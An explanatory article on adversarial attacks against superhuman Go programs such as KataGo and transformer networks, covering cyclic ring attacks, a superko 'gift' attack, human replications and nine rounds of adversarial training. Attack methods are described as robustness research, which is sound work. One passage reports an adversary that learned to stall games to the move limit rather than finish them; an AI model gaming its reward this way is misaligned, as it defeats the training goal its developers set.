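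The transformer divided the board into two-by-two patches of points and processed them in 16 layers. It received the same inputs as KataGo and used the same final layers to produce its policy and value. It learned only from its own self-play, without any of KataGo's games. Tseng and colleagues began with a four-layer version and moved to eight and then 16 layers, each time training the larger network on the smaller ones' games before it played its own.

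They estimate that training the transformer would take 563 GPU-days with the right precision setting, about a fortieth of their estimate for KataGo's 2022 network. Their run took 1,247 GPU-days because, for most of the work, they had the transformer calculate with more digits than it needed.

The transformer needed much more search than KataGo to play well. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits a move, just below the human record at the time of 3,877, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. The transformer rose to ninth place on the KGS server using 65,536 visits, spread over 64 parallel threads, which weakens play somewhat.

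The team also paid two professionals to play the program, and the games are on *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan, by 12 points. It lost to Ryan Li, a 4 dan, who opened with the Flying Dagger, and then beat him by four points after he agreed to avoid that opening. Three games are too few to confirm a rating, and Li had only five minutes plus overtime in each of his. But together with the KGS results, they show that the program was at least of professional strength.

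Without further training, the original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, where an ordinary 17 kyu player would expect to win none. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer, gradually raising the transformer's search from one visit to 2,048. The retrained adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum used in training.

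This retraining took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the computation used to train the transformer. Including the original adversary's training, the attack took more than four times the computation used to train the transformer. The result is strong evidence that transformers share the weakness, though poor evidence that they can be attacked with little computation.

The retrained adversary usually claims the centre and gets the transformer to build its ring there, on a crowded board. In one game on the project's website, the transformer closed its ring at move 248 and captured the group inside it seven moves later, which is normally how a player escapes the trap. The adversary then played back into the empty space and set up a new group. The ring was lost by move 283, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

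Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. Of the attacks he copied from the adversaries in that study, this one was the easiest to carry out. He gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that the transformer could escape only if it detected the danger early.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network by the same self-play method. It learned faster than the transformer and ended up about as strong as the eight-layer version. The adversary retrained against the transformer also beat the convolutional network easily, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training and more so as they grew stronger. The convolutional network did so at a lower level of play, which might mean that transformers resist the attack slightly better at equal strength.

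### What the transformer rules out

According to the project's website, the experiment rules out convolution as the root cause. The experiment does show that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional network. But Wu could still be right about how convolutional networks judge rings, because two kinds of network could make the same mistake in different ways, or even in the same way. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but to determine whether a long line of stones is connected, it still has to combine many small facts about neighbouring stones. Nothing in its design prevents it from learning to do this with a running total.

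Tseng and colleagues also tested the transformer on smaller boards, where rings are shorter and there is less to analyse, and the adversary still beat it on boards of 13 by 13. If 16 layers were too few to analyse a whole board, the transformer should have done noticeably better on these smaller ones.

The researchers also built a ring position by hand on an 11 by 11 board, in which Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, this fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer correctly judged the original position, giving White a 6.5% chance, so in this case more search made up for the network's error.

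Tseng and colleagues conclude from the small boards that a few extra layers are unlikely to help, but they leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly.

### A network that mixes both designs

ResTNet, a hybrid network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, has done better. Ju, Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, and the final version of the paper appeared at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025. Neither of the paper's two authors named Wu is KataGo's developer.

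For the full board, the researchers trained two ten-block networks. One was entirely convolutional, and the other included three transformer blocks. They tested both on 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo, each containing a ring.

In the first test, the networks predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Always predicting 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1, and always predicting the wrong player with certainty would give 4. The convolutional network must therefore have been confidently wrong about many of the rings. The hybrid did no better on average than always predicting 0, though it could have reached that average by judging about three quarters of the rings correctly and the rest completely wrongly.

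In the second test, the networks played on from the 24 positions against the original adversary, 30 times each, for a total of 720 games. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid. The paper's margin of about three percentage points for each figure is probably too narrow, because games that start from the same position tend to end the same way. The difference is still too large to be due to chance.

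The hybrid was also better at ladders, another pattern that stretches across the board. Ju and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal values whether a ladder would work. Half the ladders in the data worked. The prediction was right 59% of the time for the convolutional network, not much better than guessing, and 80% for the hybrid. This suggests that transformer blocks help a network combine information from distant parts of the board. Convolution may therefore be part of the problem, even if the problem can occur without it.

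However, Ju and colleagues tested the hybrid only against the original adversary, which had trained against KataGo. The pure transformer of Tseng and colleagues also lost few games to that adversary (2.5% from an empty board), but a retrained version of the adversary won 78%. The hybrid's test was harder because its games started with a ring already on the board, but nobody has reported how it does against an adversary trained to beat it.

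### Self-play and the shortage of rings

Because convolution alone does not explain the error, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. They suggest that a program whose only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way gains little from exploring, and can get stuck with a method of judging groups that fails on rings.

Suppose that KataGo, playing itself, builds a ring that is in danger. Both sides use the same network, which rates the ring as safe, so the owner sees no need to defend it and the opponent expects to gain nothing by attacking. If the ring is still on the board at the end, its stones normally count for the owner. The result then matches the mistaken estimate, so training reinforces it. An opponent with better judgement would have captured the ring, and that result would have corrected the estimate. The cyclic adversary could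 discover the error because it had a separate network, which learned only from its own results.

Ryan Li's win over the transformer with the Flying Dagger offers some support. The transformer had trained without the positions that Wu added to KataGo's training to correct the same weakness, so two very different networks developed the same two blind spots under the same training method. But the Flying Dagger is objectively difficult, and that alone might explain why both programs got it wrong.

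There is reason to doubt that shared blindness is the full explanation. After Wu began starting a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, the network's judgement of many rings changed dramatically within two months, although some kinds of ring remained hard for it. If neither side could ever punish the error, those extra games would have confirmed it. Self-play can evidently correct the network, at least in part, given enough suitable positions.

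The other reason is that a network may see few large rings in training. For ResTNet, Ju and colleagues trained both of their full-board networks on a million games between strong human players and skipped self-play to save computation. The convolutional network still misjudged rings badly. Strong humans don't misjudge rings this way, but they rarely build large ones, so their games contain few examples.

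| Program | Type of network | Learned from | Result against a cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Convolutional | Self-play | Lost 97.3% at 4,096 visits |
| Tseng and colleagues' program | Transformer | Self-play | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits, after the adversary had retrained |
| Ju and colleagues' comparison network | Convolutional | Human games | Fell to the attack in 70.4% of games that began with a ring |
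| ResTNet | Hybrid | Human games | Fell to the attack in 23.9% of games that began with a ring |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the programs. But the transformer has the weakness even though it doesn't use convolution, and the comparison network has it even without self-play training. All four were trained on games in which dangerous rings are rare. The best-supported explanation is therefore the second half of Wu's hypothesis, that the networks had too few examples to learn a rule that works for rings. Convolution probably makes a faulty rule easier to learn, and self-play probably makes it harder to correct, but the experiments don't show how much either contributes.

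The two can also reinforce each other. One LessWrong commenter imagined a convolutional network that cannot recognise rings in general. Training against an attacker might teach it to avoid rings in the top left corner, and the attacker would then move to the top right. Because the network can't represent the general answer, it would learn to avoid that corner and forget the first, and self-play could keep circling the board forever.

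KataGo's public training games could provide evidence of how much self-play contributes to the misjudgment. A program could search them for rings that a strong player would consider lost. If it matters that both sides share the same blindness, many of those rings should have survived to the end of the game because neither side played to capture them. If most were captured, the games showed the correct outcome, but too rarely for the network to learn it.

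A more direct test would train two copies of the same network for equally long, one by ordinary self-play and the other against a varied population of opponents, some trained specifically to beat it. Both would have to train on the same number of dangerous rings, since otherwise the second copy might do better only because it had more examples. Researchers would then train a new adversary against each copy. If the copy with varied opponents were much harder to beat with a ring, self-play would be a cause in its own right.

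## Training KataGo on hand-picked ring positions

David Wu began training KataGo to resist the cyclic exploit in December 2022, within weeks of the attack's publication. He wrote a set of positions based on the adversary's strategy, and 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions instead of an empty board, according to Tseng and colleagues. Training a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them is called adversarial training. Wu had earlier used hand-picked starting positions for the Flying Dagger. By late 2023, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games started from special positions, and only a small part of these were ring positions.

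KataGo still plays both sides in these games, without the adversary and without any label marking the ring as in danger. Because the attack is already under way when the game begins, the capture may be only a few moves away, and the search has a reasonable chance of finding it. When it does, the result contradicts the network's evaluation, and training corrects that evaluation slightly.

If Wu is right that vulnerable large rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, even the small share of positions in the first batch at least came close to doubling their number. Go players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. In 2023, he announced on Reddit that KataGo "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

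### The network of May 2023

The training partially worked. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports on a KataGo network from May 2023 that had trained with ring positions for five months. The original adversary had won every game against the 2022 network when that network played without search. It lost 1,882 of 2,000 games against the new network, which also played without search, so the network itself had become better at protecting its rings.

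The adversary in this test was fixed and had not been trained against the new network. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the May 2023 network. It then won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits a move and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. With only 40 games, the second figure is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 33%.

The defence made the attack require more compute and work less reliably. The original adversary started from random weights and won 94% of its games against the 2022 KataGo at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days of training. The retrained adversary used only slightly less compute and could already capture rings when it started, but it won only half as often.

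The original adversary usually got KataGo to build its ring in a corner. The retrained adversary still captured rings, but in the middle of one side. This is a little like the corner-to-corner chase that a LessWrong commenter had imagined, but there is no sign that the network forgot what it had learned earlier. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's training produced a network that never lost to the original adversary.

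### A second ring attack in December 2023

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on about 870 million rows of data since Wu introduced the ring positions, 3.3 times the May total. It had also moved to a more efficient network design with 18 blocks. Tseng and colleagues estimate the December network's rating at 3,951 with only 64 visits a move, higher than any human had reached.

They attacked it with the adversary from the May 2023 experiment, which they trained for another 1,098 GPU-days. The adversary trained first against a KataGo network from August, then against newer ones as KataGo's volunteers produced them, ending with one released on 11 December. A real attacker might train the same way while a developer keeps issuing updates.

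The resulting adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits per move and 27% at 65,536. It had trained only against victims that searched at most 1,024 visits per move, so the attack carried over to much deeper search.

*Positional adversarial training*, on the project's website, describes a game at 65,536 visits in which KataGo had loosely surrounded the bait by move 98. It could still have rescued its ring at move 210, for example by connecting on the point the adversary took next. The adversary captured the ring on move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

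The stones inside the ring formed nearly the same shape in each game, whereas the original attack had varied much more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had taught KataGo to handle many kinds of ring, so the adversary had to specialise in one that still worked. If so, the defence was partly effective, even though KataGo lost most of these games at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

The same network was also vulnerable to an attack that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from a snapshot of the original taken before it began to specialise in rings, hoping the new one would explore more widely. After about 1,700 GPU-days of further training, it won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones when the rules would stop KataGo from taking one back.

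Positional superko forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It extends the ko rule to cycles longer than two moves.

A small example shows how this can make a dead group live. Three points, A, B and C, lie in a row along the bottom edge of the board, with A in the corner. The adversary has stones directly above A and B. KataGo has stones on B, above C and on the far side of C. The adversary's group has one eye elsewhere and will die unless it gets a second.

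| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with KataGo to move | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
| KataGo plays A, the gift | KataGo | KataGo | Empty |
| The adversary plays C and captures both stones | Empty | Empty | Adversary |
| KataGo would like to play B and capture the stone on C | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
| The adversary plays B instead | Empty | Adversary | Adversary |

KataGo can't make the move in the fourth row because that would restore the starting position. It has to play elsewhere, and the adversary then fills B. Point A is now a second eye, so the adversary's group is alive. KataGo could have prevented this at the start by playing C, which connects its stone on B to the others and leaves the adversary with one eye.

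As in an ordinary ko, KataGo could recapture after making a large enough threat elsewhere, so an attacker has to leave few threats on the board. Some rule sets would allow the recapture even without a threat, because they count a position as repeated only if the same player is to move.

The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without superko, because recapturing would only put it back where it started. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. But the gift itself is legal and the forbidden move comes two turns later, so the input doesn't directly flag the mistake when KataGo makes it.

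In one game on the project's website, KataGo put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones on move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. On move 263, the adversary made an eye for a dead group at the top of the board. From then on, offering two more stones there would save the group. KataGo did so on move 344, and three moves later the group was alive. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

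During training, this adversary also learned to avoid finishing its games by prolonging ko fights until the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues cut the share to 22% by counting such games as losses, and then to zero by counting them as worse than any ordinary loss.

The gift attack is much more fragile than the ring attacks. Its win rate falls sharply once KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits a move, and it never won against the 2022 network, even at four visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, however, so he thinks it more likely that the adversary had learned to set up the gift only against the network it trained on. If he is right, the weakness had existed for years, and neither Go players nor the earlier machine searches had found it.

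### A larger ring in May 2024

Tseng and colleagues told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. The original adversary's win rate had taken several hundred million training steps to collapse with the first set of positions, but the second ring adversary's fell faster with the new ones. By May 2024, the second ring adversary was winning 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. The gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

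Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from the May 2023 experiment further, against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It gets KataGo to build a bigger, more elongated ring than the earlier attacks did.

In a sample game at 65,536 visits, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves developing the bait and playing around it before it began to surround KataGo's stones in earnest, around move 129. It also connected its own outer stones to give them more liberties, which makes it harder for KataGo to save the ring by capturing them. By the time KataGo closed the ring on move 198, the ring could no longer be saved. The adversary captured it on move 233.

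| KataGo network | Attack | Visits a move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Second ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second ring attack, not retrained | 4,096 | 3% |
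| May 2024 | Gift attack, not retrained | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

At 4,096 visits, the best ring attack did better against each successive network, but this doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat, because the adversaries had trained for different lengths of time and against different victims. The larger ring also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the attack designed for that network. Tseng and colleagues guess that the second ring adversary had found a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve, and that its long series of victims had slowed its training. They stopped training the larger-ring adversary while its win rate was still rising, so this approach could probably win more than 56% of games.

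KataGo was still harder to beat than in 2022, when the original adversary won 82% of its games against KataGo at a million visits. The May 2024 network lost less often than that with only 65,536 visits, about a fifteenth as many. Some of the improvement may come from the network's greater overall strength rather than from training on the ring positions.

### What each side paid

Tseng and colleagues say that retraining the adversary took just 8% of the computation used for the defence. This figure seems to count all of KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024, about 18,400 GPU-days, as defence. Almost all of that training was ordinary self-play, which would have continued anyway. If half a percent of the games had started from ring positions, those games would have used around 92 GPU-days, compared with the 1,448 the attacker used for the two rounds of retraining that led to the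 larger ring.

By that rough count, Wu spent far less than his attackers, but he didn't know which positions to add until somebody had found an attack that used them. A person who could defend against the earlier rings would have had no trouble with the larger one, but KataGo's training hadn't prepared it for the change.

### Beating the defended networks by hand

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended KataGo, studied the new adversaries' games and reproduced all three attacks against the December 2023 network without computer help during play. Some attacks were much harder for him than others, and the adversaries' win rates were a poor guide to which ones he would find easy.

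He won with the gift attack in March 2024, but only against KataGo at a single visit, which amounts to playing without search. At that setting, it was simple to get KataGo to give away stones, but harder to stay close enough in territory for the gifts to decide the game. Some of his earlier attempts failed because he was too far behind. In the game he won, he prepared three places for a gift. KataGo gave away stones at two of them, on moves 193 and 215, and resigned soon afterwards.

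Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo no longer offered the stones, though Pelrine could still set up the positions. Tseng and colleagues think the attacker has to strike a balance that becomes harder as KataGo searches more. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead of offering the stones. If there are none, it searches the local position and finds the outcome. The adversary, which can consult KataGo's network, can presumably balance the board more precisely than a person can.

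Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the second ring attack before he won at 512 visits in May 2024. Reproducing the adversary's shapes wasn't enough, because KataGo kept defending in time. He succeeded by combining the attack on the ring with another threat. On move 277, he filled one of the ring's liberties and also threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo let him take the tail. It could then still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside it, but it played elsewhere on move 280, and after Pelrine's reply the ring was lost.

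The adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat. It may be exploiting a subtler flaw in the network that Pelrine couldn't see from the game records. If so, he found his own way to make the attack work. KataGo also got the critical move wrong when searching with 4,096 visits, so a person could probably win at higher search settings too.

The larger ring was much easier. In July 2024, Pelrine beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He aimed for a big ring and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties. KataGo seemed to respond to the threat on move 142, when it made an eye for the ring although there were still points to take elsewhere. But it then let Pelrine surround the ring. On move 232, it could have forced a seki between the ring and one of Pelrine's groups, which would have given it time to capture another. It didn't, and he captured the ring on move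 253.

Pelrine's win over Tseng and colleagues' transformer, at 65,536 visits, was easier still, but that program had never trained on ring positions. He used the larger ring against the December 2023 network to compare its difficulty with that of the previous attack. The study reports no human win against the May 2024 network. His results show that a strong player could beat KataGo after it had trained on rings for a year, at a setting where it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. He published one win with each attack, so we can't tell from them how often he could do so.

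### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. That network wasn't the strongest of its time. KataGo's training site had announced a larger, 28-block network at the start of that month, but Tseng and colleagues chose the best network of the older 18-block design because attacking the larger one would have required them to rework their code.

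KataGo has changed considerably since then, but its release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 don't mention rings. The closest entry describes an optional feature, added in October 2025, for analysing games. If a user plays through a line until KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, the program can retain what it found when the user returns to an earlier position. This could help someone study a ring that KataGo misjudges, but it would be of little use in a match, where KataGo has to detect the danger without a user first playing through the line.

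The more important change is to the network. KataGo's release notes for May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training transformers, although the playing program could not yet run them. KataGo soon added that ability. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo has released transformer networks and that AI Sensei's game-analysis service already uses the strongest one. The company promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but it is advertising its own product and gives no results for rings.

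The new networks may well handle rings better. Wu has probably kept the ring positions in KataGo's training, which would now amount to four years of it, and the hybrid network of Ju and colleagues had some success against the original adversary. But retrained adversaries won a large share of their games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer and against every KataGo network attacked this way in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has reported testing a transformer that was also trained on ring positions.

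Shin Jin-seo didn't try to capture a ring in his July 2026 match, so it doesn't help settle the matter. A proper test would require retraining an existing adversary against a current network and measuring its win rate at several levels of search. The last such retraining took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the KataGo network that the adversary beat.

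## Nine rounds of attack and defence

David Wu could add a new kind of ring to KataGo's training only after someone had found an attack that used it. Tseng and colleagues automated both the attack and the defence. They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times to see whether they would run out of working attacks.

One round of attack and defence was unlikely to be enough. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes how Gleave's team, in 2020, trained a victim in the simulated robot games further against its adversary. The victim learned to resist that adversary, but it lost to a new one and did worse against ordinary opponents.

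### How the rounds worked

Tseng and colleagues started with KataGo's 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trained first. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the other 82% against itself, to stay strong at ordinary Go. The network learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so games against the adversary supplied about a tenth of the data for learning which moves to choose. In trial runs, shares of a fifth or above often made the network much worse at ordinary Go, and shares of a twentieth or below made it slower to learn to defend itself.

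When the victim's win rate levelled off, the team froze the victim and trained the previous round's adversary further against it. The last adversary attacked the ninth victim, and no victim trained against that adversary.

Wu's method starts self-play from positions that a person has chosen. Here, KataGo played whole games against an opponent that could capture rings, and nobody had to define a ring for either program. This takes more games, because the adversary has to set up the capture from an empty board each time. Attacks also made up a far larger share of training than the few tenths of a percent in KataGo's official training.

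| Round | Training the victim, GPU-days | Training the adversary, GPU-days | Deepest search the adversary trained against, visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

### What the victims learned

In every round, the victim was soon winning more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, it typically beat all the earlier adversaries too. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play badly apart from their one trick. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 didn't eliminate the remaining losses. Every victim stayed vulnerable when it had only a few visits.

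The victims didn't forget earlier attacks, partly by accident. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent games, and the team had sized the window to match the original network's, so it still held the games from every previous round. The LessWrong commenter had imagined KataGo learning about one corner of the board and forgetting the last. That is a real risk, but forgetting can't explain the victims' weaknesses in this experiment.

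The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against searches of up to 512 visits. The project's web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes one of the wins at 65,536 visits. By move 39, the adversary had a diamond of four stones in the centre. The victim closed a ring around the diamond by move 80, and the adversary let the ring grow while slowly surrounding it. By move 193 the victim could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it on move 231.

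Tseng and colleagues put this adversary's training at 26% of the computation used to train the victim. The adversary's total of 7,337 GPU-days includes training the original cyclic adversary and all nine rounds of attack. The victim's total of 28,296 includes KataGo's own training and the training of every adversary the victims had trained against. An attacker who already had the eighth adversary would have needed only the last 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the victim's total.

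A real attacker probably wouldn't have access to the eight intermediate victims, so the team also trained two adversaries against the ninth victim alone. One started from the early snapshot of the original adversary, taken before it specialised in rings. It used less than 5% of the victim's computation and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

This adversary also attacks a ring, but it gets KataGo to build part of the ring from bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. It is normally a very safe connection, because if the opponent plays on one empty point, the owner plays on the other. In one game, KataGo had made three joints by move 52 and a large ring by move 102. The adversary spent more than a hundred moves enclosing the ring and left many of its own stones where KataGo could have captured them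 immediately. On move 217, it threatened to split the joints. KataGo connected on moves 218 and 220, and each connection reduced the ring's liberties. A final mistake on move 222 let the adversary capture everything on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones the adversary had left exposed.

The other adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passes on its first few turns. When it plays Black, this should lose at once, because White could also pass and win by the komi, but a default setting in KataGo prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the adversary as Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training with it off would have produced another ring attack.

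Both adversaries used 600 visits a move against the victim's 512, so they might have won by searching more. The team tested this by cutting the adversaries' search to 64 visits. The adversary that starts by passing did just as well, and the one that uses bamboo joints still won more than half its games.

### The cost to ordinary strength

The training made KataGo somewhat weaker at normal Go. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the ninth victim. Tseng and colleagues rate the ninth victim at 5,017 points, 107 below the original but still more than a thousand above any human. At this setting, the undefended KataGo beat the ninth victim more often than the ninth adversary did, although it won by playing better Go.

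Go doesn't require this trade-off, since a perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit. The team was willing to give up some strength for robustness, but part of the lost strength may come from its simplifications to KataGo's self-play, which used a single set of rules and dropped handicap games and several other features. To separate the two causes, the team would have needed another copy of KataGo, trained with the same simplified self-play but no adversary.

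### Why the training left holes

One possible reason is that the attacks were too few and too similar. Each adversary started from the one before, and all nine attacked rings, though the details varied. The first tended to use a small living group as bait, and the second used a very large one. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed territory of its own and let KataGo invade it, so that KataGo itself cut off the bait. In rounds seven and eight, the bait contained kos. To a human player these are versions of one trick, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the rest.

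Wu thinks that the network faces a much larger set of problems. In a LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's article about its defences, he lists about ten ways in which fights over rings differ. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and may have a big eye, a small one or none. The bait may be alive, dead or unsettled. Each group's number of liberties also matters, as do any kos. Ten features with only two variants each would give 1,024 combinations, though many would need the same defence. Once an adversary has found a weakness that works, its training does little to push it towards a second, so Wu expects each adversary to settle more or less arbitrarily on one or two. If so, nine rounds could cover only a tiny part of the problem.

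The team ran few attacks because each one took so much computation. It spent 5,114 GPU-days on adversaries and 282 on victims, a ratio of about 18 to 1, or about 15 to 1 without the ninth adversary, which no victim trained against. The need to save computation also made some attacks weaker. The team cut training short in rounds six and eight, and the adversaries from those rounds, like the one from round five, did poorly against victims that used 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a victim learns much from such weak opponents, so there were probably fewer than nine useful rounds.

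But a shortage of attacks is a problem only because the network learns so little from each one. A novice who has been told to capture the group inside the ring needs no further examples. KataGo's official training used a wider range of rings and still left the program vulnerable to a larger one. The two defences also shared some weaknesses. The ninth adversary won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network.

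The victims learned something more general than the exact rings they had seen. Tseng and colleagues tested them against an adversary they had never met, the ring adversary that the team had trained to beat the December 2023 network. The victims got steadily better at resisting it up to round four and then stopped improving. The adversary won only 5% of its games against the ninth victim. This is an easy test, because the adversary relies on an unusually narrow kind of ring, but victims that had merely memorised their training games would not have improved at all. The victims seem to have learned rules that cover some neighbouring cases and fail on others, since a network that counted a ring's liberties correctly would hardly have lost 81% of its games to the attack with bamboo joints.

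Self-play made up 82% of the victims' games, so in principle it could cover the rest. Wu argues that it does this for ordinary fights between large groups, which also come in countless varieties, because it explores enough of them for the network to evaluate most of them decently. He argues that rings are too rare for this, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. He gives a similar reason for the gift attack. The superko rule almost never matters in a normal game, and the network's predictions in the gift attack's positions don't change with the rule.

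The nine rounds probably failed mainly because KataGo generalises too little from one ring fight to the next, so it needs to see a great many kinds. Self-play rarely produces them, and each adversary supplies only one or two and takes several hundred GPU-days to train. An earlier section described a stronger claim about self-play, that two players with the same blind spot never punish each other's mistakes. This can't be the main reason for the failure, because the adversary punished the victim's mistakes in nearly a fifth of the games, and the victim then corrected those particular mistakes within days of computing.

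### Would more rounds have worked?

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any fixed attack takes so little computation. Some of their results support this. The first adversary needed 238 GPU-days of training to reach victims with 1,024 visits, while the ninth needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach victims with 512. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) also report that new attacks on the defended programs took more computation than attacks on the undefended KataGo.

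Progress is clearest when KataGo searches deeply. After 2,223 GPU-days of training, the original adversary won 97% of its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary that uses bamboo joints stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, including the training of its early snapshot, and was then winning only 4% of its games against the ninth victim at the same setting. The defence therefore seems to have made it much harder for an outsider to find an attack that works against deep search.

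The defence caused no delay at low search. After 500 GPU-days, the same adversary was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. The ninth adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so deep search doesn't protect the ninth victim from every attack.

The 4% may not be an upper limit either, since the original adversary also stalled before it suddenly learned to beat deep search. The starting point seems to matter a lot. When the team started an adversary from KataGo's own 2022 network, its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other runs had clearly improved. A failed attack may therefore mean only that one run got stuck. The rising compute figures in the table call for the same caution because the runs had different starting points and stopping rules.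 The team thinks it could have saved about 420 GPU-days in round four by skipping an intermediate victim.

Continuing in the same way would also take a lot of computing power. The nine adversaries took an average of 568 GPU-days each, so a hundred more rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days for the attacks alone, compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. If Wu is right about the number of different ring fights, a hundred rounds might not be enough. The weakness hasn't disappeared for players either. Ke Jie, a former world number one, said in a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, according to 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), though he didn't say which versions he meant.

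### Cheaper attacks

Because finding attacks was the bottleneck, Tseng and colleagues suggest producing them with less computation. One candidate is latent adversarial training, in which the trainer directly alters the values inside KataGo's network until it makes a mistake, then trains the network to play correctly despite the change. The trainer doesn't have to search for moves that lead KataGo into a bad position, so no adversary that can play a whole game is needed. However, some of the altered values may not correspond to any possible position, so the network might learn to resist disturbances that never occur on a board.

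Self-play can also be steered towards positions that the network badly misjudges. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a modified search that does this for chess programs. In one example, the network rated a position as almost exactly even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a search rated it −0.82. A normal search would have avoided that position, so the network would not have learned from it. The method depends on the search finding the mistake, and KataGo often misses a well-hidden ring capture even with ten million visits, so the method would probably help most with short traps.

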